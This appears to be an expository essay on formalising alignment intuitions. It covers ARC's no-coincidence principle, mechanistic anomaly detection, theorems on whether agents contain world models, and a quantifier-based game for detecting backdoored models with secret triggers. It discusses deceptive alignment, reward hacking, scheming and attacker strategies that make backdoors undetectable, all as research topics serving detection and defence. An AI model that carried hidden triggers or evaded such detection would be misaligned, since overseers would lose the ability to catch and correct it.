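# How an alignment intuition becomes a well-posed conjecture

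## What makes an alignment intuition a well-posed conjecture

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. Some researchers try to work out mathematically, in advance, which systems will behave badly and which methods could detect it. Most of this theory starts from informal claims, such as that most goals lead to power-seeking, or that surprising behaviour has an explanation. Nobody can prove or refute these claims as people usually state them, because the words in them have no fixed meaning. To turn one into mathematics, someone has to choose what its words refer to. Different choices give different statements, some of which can be true while others are false or open.

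### A disagreement with no end

The sentence "if a network behaves surprisingly, there is a reason inside it" is too vague to settle a disagreement, because "surprisingly", "reason" and "inside" can all be reinterpreted to fit the case at hand. The network here is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers adjusted by training. Someone who doubts the sentence might point to a language model that solves mathematics problems at a high rate for reasons nobody can give. A believer can answer that the reason exists but nobody has found it yet. If the doubter then points to a model that continues "Barack" with "Obama", and asks what reason for that could be inside the model, the believer can reply that this behaviour is not surprising, or that the weights storing the association are the reason.

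Researchers have had much the same argument. David Matolcsi worked until January 2025 at the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he argued that nothing within the language model GPT-2 explains why it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The explanation lies in the history of the world, and within the network the pairing is a brute fact about the training data. He worried about where to draw the line between brute facts and behaviours that need an explanation. If someone counts "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, a deceptive model passes inspection.

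A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that its view had changed. The Center had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts too. It now held that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts enter only with data from an unknown source. The sentence about reasons inside networks could have stayed the same, even though the Center now thought the queen's value had an explanation.

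The sentence also combines two claims that deserve very different levels of confidence. Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, separates them in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

### Intuition, conjecture, well-posed

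An *intuition*, as used here, is an informal claim that people find plausible but that has no agreed truth conditions. A *conjecture* is a precise statement that people believe but have not proved. The practical difference is that a conjecture can be refuted. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Because the conjecture was precise, people who believed it could not reinterpret it to avoid the counterexample.

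Precision alone is cheap, though. A conjecture is *well-posed*, in the sense used here, when all its terms have definitions, no trivial argument settles it, and its truth or falsity bears on the intuition behind it. The sentence about reasons shows how each condition can fail:

- Leave "reason" undefined and the argument above goes on for ever.
- Let "reason" mean "a program that reproduces the behaviour". Every network now has a reason, because the network is such a program. The statement is exact and true, and nobody learns anything from it.
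- Restrict the claim to networks with ten weights, each of them 0 or 1. There are 1,024 of these for any given wiring, so a computer can try them all. The answer might well surprise someone, but it would hardly move anyone's opinion about large language models.

Mathematicians will know "well-posed" from Jacques Hadamard, who used it for problems about differential equations. He called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed in this sense, but inferring the bar's earlier temperatures from its present ones is not, because tiny measurement errors lead to huge errors in the result. Here the term describes how a claim is stated, not whether it is stable. Formal statements of intuitions tend to be unstable, since a small change of wording can turn a true one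 into a false one.

### From principle to machine-checked proof

Between a slogan and a theorem there are intermediate stages, and it matters which one a claim has reached.

The running example is based on an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of π instead of 10%, Gowers would expect somebody to be able to explain why. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center reports that some researchers share this intuition and others do not. It says it wrote a formal statement partly because it seems difficult to argue about whether such an informal one is true.

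A semi-formal statement is mathematically exact except for at least one undefined term. An example is the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, which claims that an estimator working from a network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling in the same running time. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives formulas for the estimator's running time and error, but it also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. The Center's researchers say that their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. That is probably true of a small group that talks every day, but an outsider who builds an estimator that satisfies both formulas still cannot be sure that it satisfies the principle.

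In a fully formal statement, every word has a definition. The Center's no-coincidence conjecture, on short checkable explanations for circuits with a certain very unlikely property, nearly meets this standard. The last stage is machine-checked, meaning that someone has written the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

One attempt to go through these stages ended in December 2026. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, wanted a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". They proposed searching for estimators that strictly beat random sampling, a purely formal property that AI systems can work with much more easily, and conjectured that such estimators always exist. After about a person-year of work on the conjecture, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal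 version of it. The team verified in Lean that the counterexample was valid, but they had to judge for themselves whether it mattered. They concluded that it revealed a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording, and that the matching sampling principle survived. The substitute was also too broad, because some estimators that spread their sample points evenly beat random sampling, and nobody would call them mechanistic.

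### Circuits, proofs and averages

The formal statements in this field use a few ideas from probability and from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require.

A *Boolean circuit* consists of wires that carry 0 or 1 and gates that combine them by AND, OR and NOT. Five gates can compute the majority vote of three bits, with three ANDs that each take a different pair of bits and two ORs that combine the results. This circuit outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs. Theorists use circuits as stand-ins for neural networks because a computer runs a network by doing operations of this sort on bits.

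An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Running a circuit once takes polynomial time, about one step per gate, but trying every input does not. A circuit with 100 input bits has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, about $10^{30}$, and a machine that tried a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. "Efficient" will mean polynomial time unless a statement sets a sharper bound.

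*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does this circuit ever output 1?" is in NP, and the proof is an input on which it does. *coNP* is the class where every "no" has such a proof. "Does this circuit always output 1?" is in coNP. For the majority circuit, for example, the input 000 proves the "no". Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to be different, which would mean that some circuits that always output 1 have no short, efficiently checkable proof that they do.

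The algorithm that does the checking, called a *verifier*, reads an object, here a circuit, together with a supporting string π, and accepts or rejects. Finding π can be very hard even when checking it is quick. The Alignment Research Center calls π an *advice string*, but complexity theorists mostly use "advice" for a string that depends only on the length of the input. That usage goes back to Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, and *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (2026) follows it. The Center's π can be different for every circuit, so it is closer to what complexity theorists call a witness. It may also fall short of a proof, because a verifier for the no-coincidence conjecture may wrongly accept a small share of random circuits. The Center notes that a version without this allowance would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

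A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If the majority circuit's three input bits are fair coin flips, it outputs 1 half the time. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9, it outputs 1 about 97% of the time. So a claim about what a circuit does "on average" isn't true or false until someone specifies the input distribution.

The obvious way to estimate a circuit's average output, or *mean*, is by sampling: run the circuit on $m$ random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $m$, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit whose true mean is 0.49 but for which a rough calculation from its structure gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, because they reduce the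 typical error to 0.005. But if a model does something catastrophic on only one input in $10^{18}$, it will take around $10^{18}$ samples to see it once.

### The choices

With these terms in hand, it is possible to say what a formal version of an intuition has to settle.

| Choice | Question | What goes wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Which mathematical things stand for "network", "behaviour" and "reason"? | Either side can escape a counterexample by redefining a word. |
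| Quantifiers | What is "for all", what is "there exists", and in what order? | A method that may depend on the case can have the answer built in. |
| Worst or average case | Does the claim cover objects an adversary built, or typical draws from a distribution? | A result about random networks passes for a guarantee about trained ones. |
| Efficiency | Which steps must run in polynomial time? | Trying every possible input counts as a solution. |
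| Allowed error | How often, and by how much, may the method be wrong? | With no tolerance the claim may be hopeless; with unlimited tolerance a constant answer satisfies it. |
| Toy instance | Which special case should someone try first? | Work stalls on the general claim, or starts on a case that is easy for reasons peculiar to it. |

The order of quantifiers is the easiest of these to get wrong. In one version of the sentence about reasons, there is an efficient verifier such that, for every circuit with a given surprising property, some short π makes the verifier accept, while for most random circuits no π does. If each circuit can instead have its own verifier, the claim becomes trivially true, since for any circuit there is a verifier that accepts that circuit and rejects all others. In ordinary English, both versions would be written as "surprising circuits have checkable explanations".

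### An intuition that has resisted: mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason. The standard illustration, from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Throughout the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On some new input, the model again predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, but because a robber has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The task is to tell these cases apart by looking at how the model arrived at its prediction.

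Michael Winer of the Center wrote in June 2026, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that a solution would cure both deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, and reward hacking, where a model earns its score by means nobody intended. He also wrote that nobody had turned this hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he could not begin to say how it would work.

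Part of the problem has a formal description. Given a function $f$ that scores the model's output, a training set $D$, and a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference between $f(x^*)$ and the average of $f$ on $D$ comes from the "normal reasons" behind the variation on $D$. Only the phrase "normal reasons" lacks a formal definition.

"Reasons" needs a definition of explanation, and in 2022 the Alignment Research Center said it had no adequate one. *MAD Agenda*, an undated research page that tries to make the problem precise, says the biggest theoretical difficulty is testing how good an explanation is, even with unlimited computing time. One candidate test is causal scrubbing, from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It replaces the model's input with another that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

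An example from Redwood shows how a false explanation can pass a scrubbing test. A model plays a game in which it may guess whether a logical formula has a solution. In easy mode it guesses. In hard mode a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it abstains and scores zero. The false explanation is that in hard mode the model always knows the answer. Under this explanation, scrubbing replaces a hard-mode input, half the time, with an easy-mode input on which the model happened to guess correctly. The scrubbed model then averages 5 points in hard mode, above the real model's zero, because the replacement inputs were selected for correct guesses.

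"Reasons" must also be defined so that someone can count them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internals of networks, points out that anomaly detection depends on knowing what an individual mechanism is. Current tools identify which learned features are active on an input, but not the mechanisms that the network's parameters implement.

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal for defining "normal" was to pick a small number ε, larger than the share of the training behaviour that bad reasons could account for. A partial explanation is "plausibly good" if it still covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of that behaviour. If some plausibly good partial explanation fails to cover the new case, the new case is suspect. The definition is incomplete because it needs a measure of how much behaviour a partial explanation covers, which nobody has for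 a general network. Even with such a measure, the test could flag innocent inputs. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, a partial explanation can leave out any one of them, and an innocent input that relies on the missing mechanism looks suspect. The Center considered this problem mild and manageable, and was more concerned about novelty. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering.

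Other researchers have filled the gaps by stipulating definitions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contains a rule for flagging anomalies, but the rule presupposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that turns informal arguments into numerical estimates, and constructing a good one is an open problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines "normal" as consistent with a trusted set of examples, and uses influence functions, which capture how far two examples depend on the same parameters, as a proxy for "same mechanism". This can be computed, but it may not be the right measure, because in the Center's original account of deceptive alignment, honest and treacherous behaviour run through the same parts of the model. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formally defines a mechanistic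 anomaly as a change to one of the causal links between variables, as opposed to a faulty measurement. But this definition applies to data with an underlying causal graph, and no one has agreed on what the corresponding graph of a trained network would be.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes experiments that can go ahead without a principled definition of "reasons". Winer says that many colleagues at the Center remain optimistic that a formal definition is possible, but that they have mostly set the problem aside while they try to understand why models perform well at all. Similarly, Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still believes explanations will help to identify the causes behind what the cameras show, and that he expects the bottleneck to be finding those explanations.

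## Defining the objects: agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

Mechanistic anomaly detection is stuck because nobody can define "normal reasons". Researchers have made more progress with another intuition, that a system which reliably achieves goals in many environments must contain something like a model of the world, goals, and a search for actions that serve those goals. Both the behaviour ("reliably achieves goals") and the structure (what the system must "contain") need definitions.

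### From Garrabrant's question to Altair's formalism

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said the question was not well specified, and thought the real task might be to find definitions that make the answer yes without making it empty. The answer would be empty if, for example, we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. The implication would then hold by definition, but we still would not know which behaviours those are.

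The definition of agent-like behaviour must refer only to a system's inputs and outputs. The definition of agent-like structure must be able to distinguish between two programs that behave identically, since otherwise it is just another description of behaviour.

The usual counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists a response for every situation. It can behave exactly like an agent without doing any reasoning. Garrabrant did not think this refutes the claim, because someone may have had to run an agent to fill in the table. His longer version of the claim therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. One commenter asked whether the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, is an agent or whether evolution did the searching. Garrabrant was inclined to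 count evolution. But that makes the claim much less useful to someone inspecting a neural network, because every trained network has a search for good weights in its history.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, posed a version of the problem about systems that steer far-away parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress. In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six who worked on the problem for a few hours a week at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. His *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sets out the definitions that a theorem would need. Altair wanted to formalize the many informal arguments about how likely training is to produce a dangerous kind of AI, such as one that schemes against its developers. He wrote that a disproof would excite him as much as a proof.

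### Four definitions

In Altair's setting, an environment and a *policy* interact repeatedly. At each step, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment changes in response. Anything that plays this role counts as a policy, whether or not it is an agent.

The first thing to define is the class of environments. If the class is too simple, a simple trick will succeed in all of them. For example, following the left wall always leads to the end of a maze without loops, but nobody would call that rule an agent.

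The next object to define is a measure of performance, a number for how well a policy has done by time $T$ across the whole class. Altair left the choice of measure open but thought expected utility was the natural one. Expected utility requires a utility function over states of the environment and a probability distribution over environments. Using it doesn't assume that successful policies are themselves utility maximisers, since a policy can raise its score in some other way.

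By any fixed time $T$, a policy can have produced only finitely many action sequences, so only finitely many scores are possible. If the threshold for "reliably" keeps rising, it eventually excludes every policy. Altair therefore measures the gap $\varepsilon$ between a policy's score and the ideal score.

Structure is the hardest term to define. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those outcomes. He has no formula for measuring this structure, but he wants a measure that assigns 1 to a policy with this structure and perhaps 0 to a lookup table.

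One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Garrabrant suggested that a world model might be anything with high mutual information with the environment. A toy example in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) shows why this is not enough. Two fair coin flips produce the bits $z$ and $n$, and the right action depends only on $z$. One agent has learned the rule and stores $z$, a second memorises all four combinations and stores both bits, and a third stores only $n$. The mutual information between memory and $z$ is 1 bit for the first two agents and 0 bits for the third, so it identifies the agent that stored the wrong bit but doesn't distinguish the rule-learner from the memoriser.

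Looking for separate modules may miss real agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the parts of the brain that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles and store memories. A measure that required a detachable planning module might therefore give a human a low score.

With these four objects, and an upper limit $L$ on the length of the policy's program, Altair can describe the theorem he would like. It would give a function $f$ such that every policy within the length limit that comes within $\varepsilon$ of ideal performance by time $T$ has a degree of structure of at least $f(L, T, \varepsilon)$. This is trivially true if $f$ is always zero, so the theorem also requires $f$ to approach 1 as $T$ grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because most of its objects have a type but no definition.

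### How large is the lookup table?

The limit on program length is there to exclude lookup tables. Suppose a policy receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps and then chooses one of four actions. A complete table has a row for every sequence of observations that the policy might have seen so far:

$$10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ rows}.$$

Each row stores an action, which takes two bits. Even if the rows come in a fixed order and need no labels, the 20-step table takes up about 28 exabytes, or 28 billion gigabytes. Suppose that a real agent for the same task fits into one megabyte. The table becomes larger than the agent at the seventh step and grows about tenfold with each step after that. A length limit of one megabyte therefore allows the agent and excludes the 20-step table.

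The limit does not rule out the table over short horizons. With two possible observations and five steps, the table has 62 rows and takes 124 bits, which is probably fewer than any program that plans would need. This is why Altair's statement concerns long times. The limit also rules out the table only if the class of environments is diverse. If there are only 100 environments and nothing in them is random, a deterministic policy can meet at most 100 different observation histories, so 2,000 rows are enough to cover all 20 steps.

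The limit excludes only tables written out in full. A one-megabyte program could run an agent on every possible history, store the answers, and then look them up. That program is short, but it contains an agent, much as Garrabrant expected. The open question is whether every short program that performs this well contains one. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that it must, because a table is infeasible in any complex setting, so whatever selects the best action already contains a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. The size calculation shows only that a short, successful program must exploit regularities in its task, which it could do with rules of thumb that predict nothing, such as the left-wall rule.

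Altair suggests a second way to exclude tables, by enlarging the class of environments until the table has no row for some of what happens.

### What the 2024 theorem proves

Researchers at Google DeepMind proved theorems by using a weaker definition of agent-like structure. They dropped the planner and the values, and required only a world model that someone could compute from the agent's choices.

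In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that sees some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility. They model the world as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and must choose well without retraining. *Regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

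The theorem's two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment, which rules out most tasks with several steps, and that the best policy depends on what the environment is like. For almost all tasks that meet these assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, along with its probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent has a small regret δ rather than zero, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links.

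The recovery works by finding the points at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose one intervention makes the first of two options better by an unknown amount $a$, and another makes the second option better by a known amount $b$. If an optimal agent is told that the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, it chooses the first option when $qa > (1-q)b$. If its choice switches at $q = 0.25$, then $a = 3b$. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions yields enough equations to solve for the network.

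Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. They therefore call the policy and the model "informationally equivalent".

### What the 2025 theorem proves

Most agents act more than once, and their actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers such agents. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability $P$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, does not randomise, and takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state, then take that action", or several such sequences joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

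The competence assumption is that for every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. The theorem says that its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An observer can recover $P$ by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent must visit state $s$ and take action $a$ ten times, and before starting it must commit to predicting either that at most $r$ of the ten attempts will lead to $s'$ or that more than $r$ will. Its first action reveals its choice. Suppose the true probability of reaching $s'$ is 0.3. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, so for $r = 2$ an optimal agent bets on "more". The chance of at most three is 65%, so for $r = 3$ it bets on "at most". From this switch alone, the observer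 can infer that $P$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts narrow the range.

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.07. For a rare transition with $P = 0.001$, the guaranteed error is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. The theorem gives no guarantee at $n = 1$. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best.

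The theorem also requires many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single reward carries $n \log m$ bits about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. That is about 46 bits for 20 states and five actions, while a full model of that environment has up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery on random environments of that size. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. So the assumption is stronger than necessary for recovery, at least in small environments.

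### Extracted from behaviour, or represented inside?

Other researchers have read the result as a claim about what agents must contain. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, cites it as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. The conference version of the cited paper was even titled *General agents need world models*.

But the theorem also applies to the lookup table. If the key of each row includes the goal and every row gives the best action, the table meets the competence assumption, and an observer can recover the transition probabilities from it by the same either-or questions. In this sense the table "contains" a world model, although it is what Altair wanted to exclude. The recovered model depends only on the policy, so two programs that behave identically yield the same model. By the second requirement above, the theorem's "world model" is therefore a property of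 behaviour.

Richens and colleagues write that the theorem shows a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also have a good argument that the information comes from the agent, because their algorithm is the same for every agent and environment and takes only the policy as input. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, usually train a separate probe on each network's internal activity, so it can be unclear how much of the model is in the network and how much is in the probe. The argument establishes that the information is there, but leaves open whether the agent stores it in a usable form.

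Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's post, described a less artificial case than a table. One agent might build its world model and its plan by gradient descent, making many small improvements to each. Another agent could interleave the two processes and improve its plan directly. This second agent needs more computation but should end up with the same plan, without ever storing a current best model of the world. An observer could infer accurate probabilities from its choices even though they aren't stored in its memory.

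Conversely, an agent might have an excellent world model but plan badly with it. It would then fail the competence assumption, and, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, their algorithm might miss a model that a probe could find.

Even so, the 2025 definition improves on the one in Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must model it. Both DeepMind papers point out that the theorem's "model" is only a deterministic rule from states to actions, and that a rule that always gives the same action qualifies. The newer theorems at least require a model that predicts what happens next.

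### Results of 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could flip a coin on every either-or question and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that two alternatives per goal are enough, whereas the original proof used goals with exponentially many alternatives.

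The extension to agents that cannot see the full state is more surprising, because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same. This is possible because the either-or goals have no deadline, so an agent can commit to a prediction and then wander at random until it has made the required attempts. It uses its knowledge only in the first choice, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If goals are instead defined only by observations, an agent in that world can be optimal while knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, so the result is false under that definition.

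*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a claim about an agent's internal structure. Its theorems assume low regret only on average over a set of tests, and one of them concerns memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a certain event has a 75% chance after the first and a 25% chance after the second. An agent with the same memory state after both must bet the same way each time, so its success rate is on average a third lower than it could have been. If such pairs come up often in the tests, an agent with low regret must have different memory states after the two histories in a pair.

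This tells us which distinctions an agent's memory must preserve, but not how it must store them. A lookup table keyed on complete histories passes because it never confuses two histories. Nayebi also shows that when part of the state is hidden, simple yes-or-no bets don't generally reveal an agent's predictions. An agent that assigns an event probability 0.6 bets the same way as one that assigns it 0.9. Offering the bet against lotteries with different odds solves this. He stresses that a theorem of this kind covers only the distinctions that the tests check.

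Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the competence assumption. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a non-optimal, deterministic policy that looks only at the current state misses the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. The 2025 theorem still holds, since it fixes a maximum depth and allows agents to remember their history, but the result makes uniform competence look unrealistic as an assumption. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, their error bound is about 0.03, half the earlier one, although it does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Their certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but cannot be used to learn about an unknown one.

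The original intuition has by now become at least six different statements.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Every program that behaves like an agent has a world model, a planner and values inside it. | False, because of the lookup table. |
| Every program that behaves like an agent has such a structure inside it or somewhere in its history. | Informal. It risks being trivial if training and evolution count. |
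| Every sufficiently short program that performs nearly ideally for long enough has a high degree of agent structure. | Not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of structure. |
| Low regret under all mixtures of local interventions determines a causal model of the environment. | Richens and Everitt proved it for almost all one-decision tasks in which the decision does not affect the utility through the environment. |
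| Near-optimal success on all goals up to depth $n$ determines the transition probabilities approximately. | Richens and colleagues proved it for $n > 1$, and Cifuentes extended it to hidden states. It is false for immediate goals, and it can fail for goals about observations. |
| Low average regret forces an agent's memory to separate histories that call for opposite confident bets. | Nayebi proved it, for the histories and bets that the tests cover. |

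## The order of quantifiers: detecting a backdoor in a model

The 2025 theorem on world models supplies one procedure that works on every competent agent, which is a stronger claim than that every agent has some procedure of its own. The same difference matters to someone who wants to test models for a *backdoor*, a hidden modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret *trigger* and normally on almost all others. Write $M$ for a model and $T$ for a test that outputs "backdoored" or "clean":

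$$\forall M\ \exists T:\ T \text{ is right about } M$$
$$\exists T\ \forall M:\ T \text{ is right about } M$$

The first line is true but useless. If $M$ has a backdoor, let $T$ be the test that always outputs "backdoored", and otherwise the test that always outputs "clean". The second line requires a single test that is right about every model, which is what a defender needs. It implies the first line, but not conversely.

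### Games as quantifiers

The order of more than two quantifiers is hard to follow, so it helps to imagine a game in which a defender picks the test and an attacker picks the model. "There exists" is a move by the player who wins if the statement is true, and "for all" is a move by the opponent. Whoever moves later can respond to the earlier moves. In the second line above, the defender commits to a test, and the attacker then looks for a model that the test gets wrong. If chance makes one of the moves, the statement averages over the possible outcomes at that point.

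Negating a statement turns each "for all" into "there exists" and vice versa, so "no test works for every model" means that for every test, some model defeats it. In some games, one of the two players must have a winning strategy. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) uses this fact for finite safety games, in which a defender tries to keep a system out of forbidden states. If the defender has no winning strategy in such a game, that is a theorem about the game, not just a failure to find one.

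Alternating quantifiers also make questions computationally harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers backdoors in image classifiers, where the question is whether there exists a small patch of pixels such that every image carrying it gets a chosen label. Even someone who has the right patch cannot quickly confirm it, because the claim covers every image. The paper shows that this question is at least as hard as any other of the form "there exists a short string such that for all short strings, an easily checked condition holds". Complexity theorists call the class of such questions $\Sigma_2^p$ and expect it to be larger than NP. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) places in the same class the question of whether some defence of limited length stops every prompt of limited length from leaking a secret.

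In these questions the defender has only the model. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has no particular input to examine. But a defender who monitors a model in use also has the input the model is about to process, and could try to tell whether it is a trigger.

### The game, step by step

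Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this easier task into a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They wanted a formal analogue of deceptive alignment, in which the trigger represents a cue that training is over.

The game concerns a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. The defender fixes a detection strategy before the game starts, and the attacker knows this strategy.

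1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker, having seen the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives, either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
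5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right in the clean case and rejecting is right in the backdoored case. If $f^*$ broke the rules of step 3, the defender wins the backdoored case automatically.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$, labelled by that function, but is not told what the original function would have output.

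The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy $A$ wins with at least that probability, whatever the attacker does. As a chain of quantifiers:

$$\exists A\ \ \forall \mathcal D\ \ \forall f\in\mathcal F:\quad \mathop{\mathbb E}_{x^*\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\min_{f^*\in\mathcal F}\Pr(A\text{ wins})\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ is the average over random triggers. The minimum is inside the average because the attacker picks the worst $f^*$ for each trigger separately.

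### Moving one choice

Two changes to the order make the defender's task trivial. The first puts "there exists $A$" after "for all $f$", so that each original function can have its own strategy. The strategy can then have $f$ built in, and it always wins by checking whether the function it receives agrees with $f$ on the given input. This is the useless first line from the start of the section, although it does describe a defender who has a clean copy of the model.

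Now suppose the attacker has to fix $f^*$ before the trigger is drawn at random. The two functions disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so the trigger is almost never an input where they disagree, and the attacker almost never has a legal backdoor. A defender who accepts everything wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$.

Letting the attacker pick the trigger makes defence impossible. The attacker can find two functions that agree on nearly all inputs and choose an input where they differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender can't tell which one was modified. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the game needs some way to break this symmetry, and that choosing the trigger at random is a simple way to do it.

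However, a random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. Christiano and colleagues demonstrate this with *indicator functions*, each of which outputs 1 on a single marked input and 0 on all others. Let $\mathcal D$ be uniform. The attacker chooses an original function that marks the trigger and a backdoored version that marks some other random input, so the two disagree on only two inputs. Whether the function is clean or backdoored, the defender receives a function that marks one random input, together with an unrelated random input. No strategy can therefore beat a coin flip, even with unlimited computing time. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor that the original function already had.

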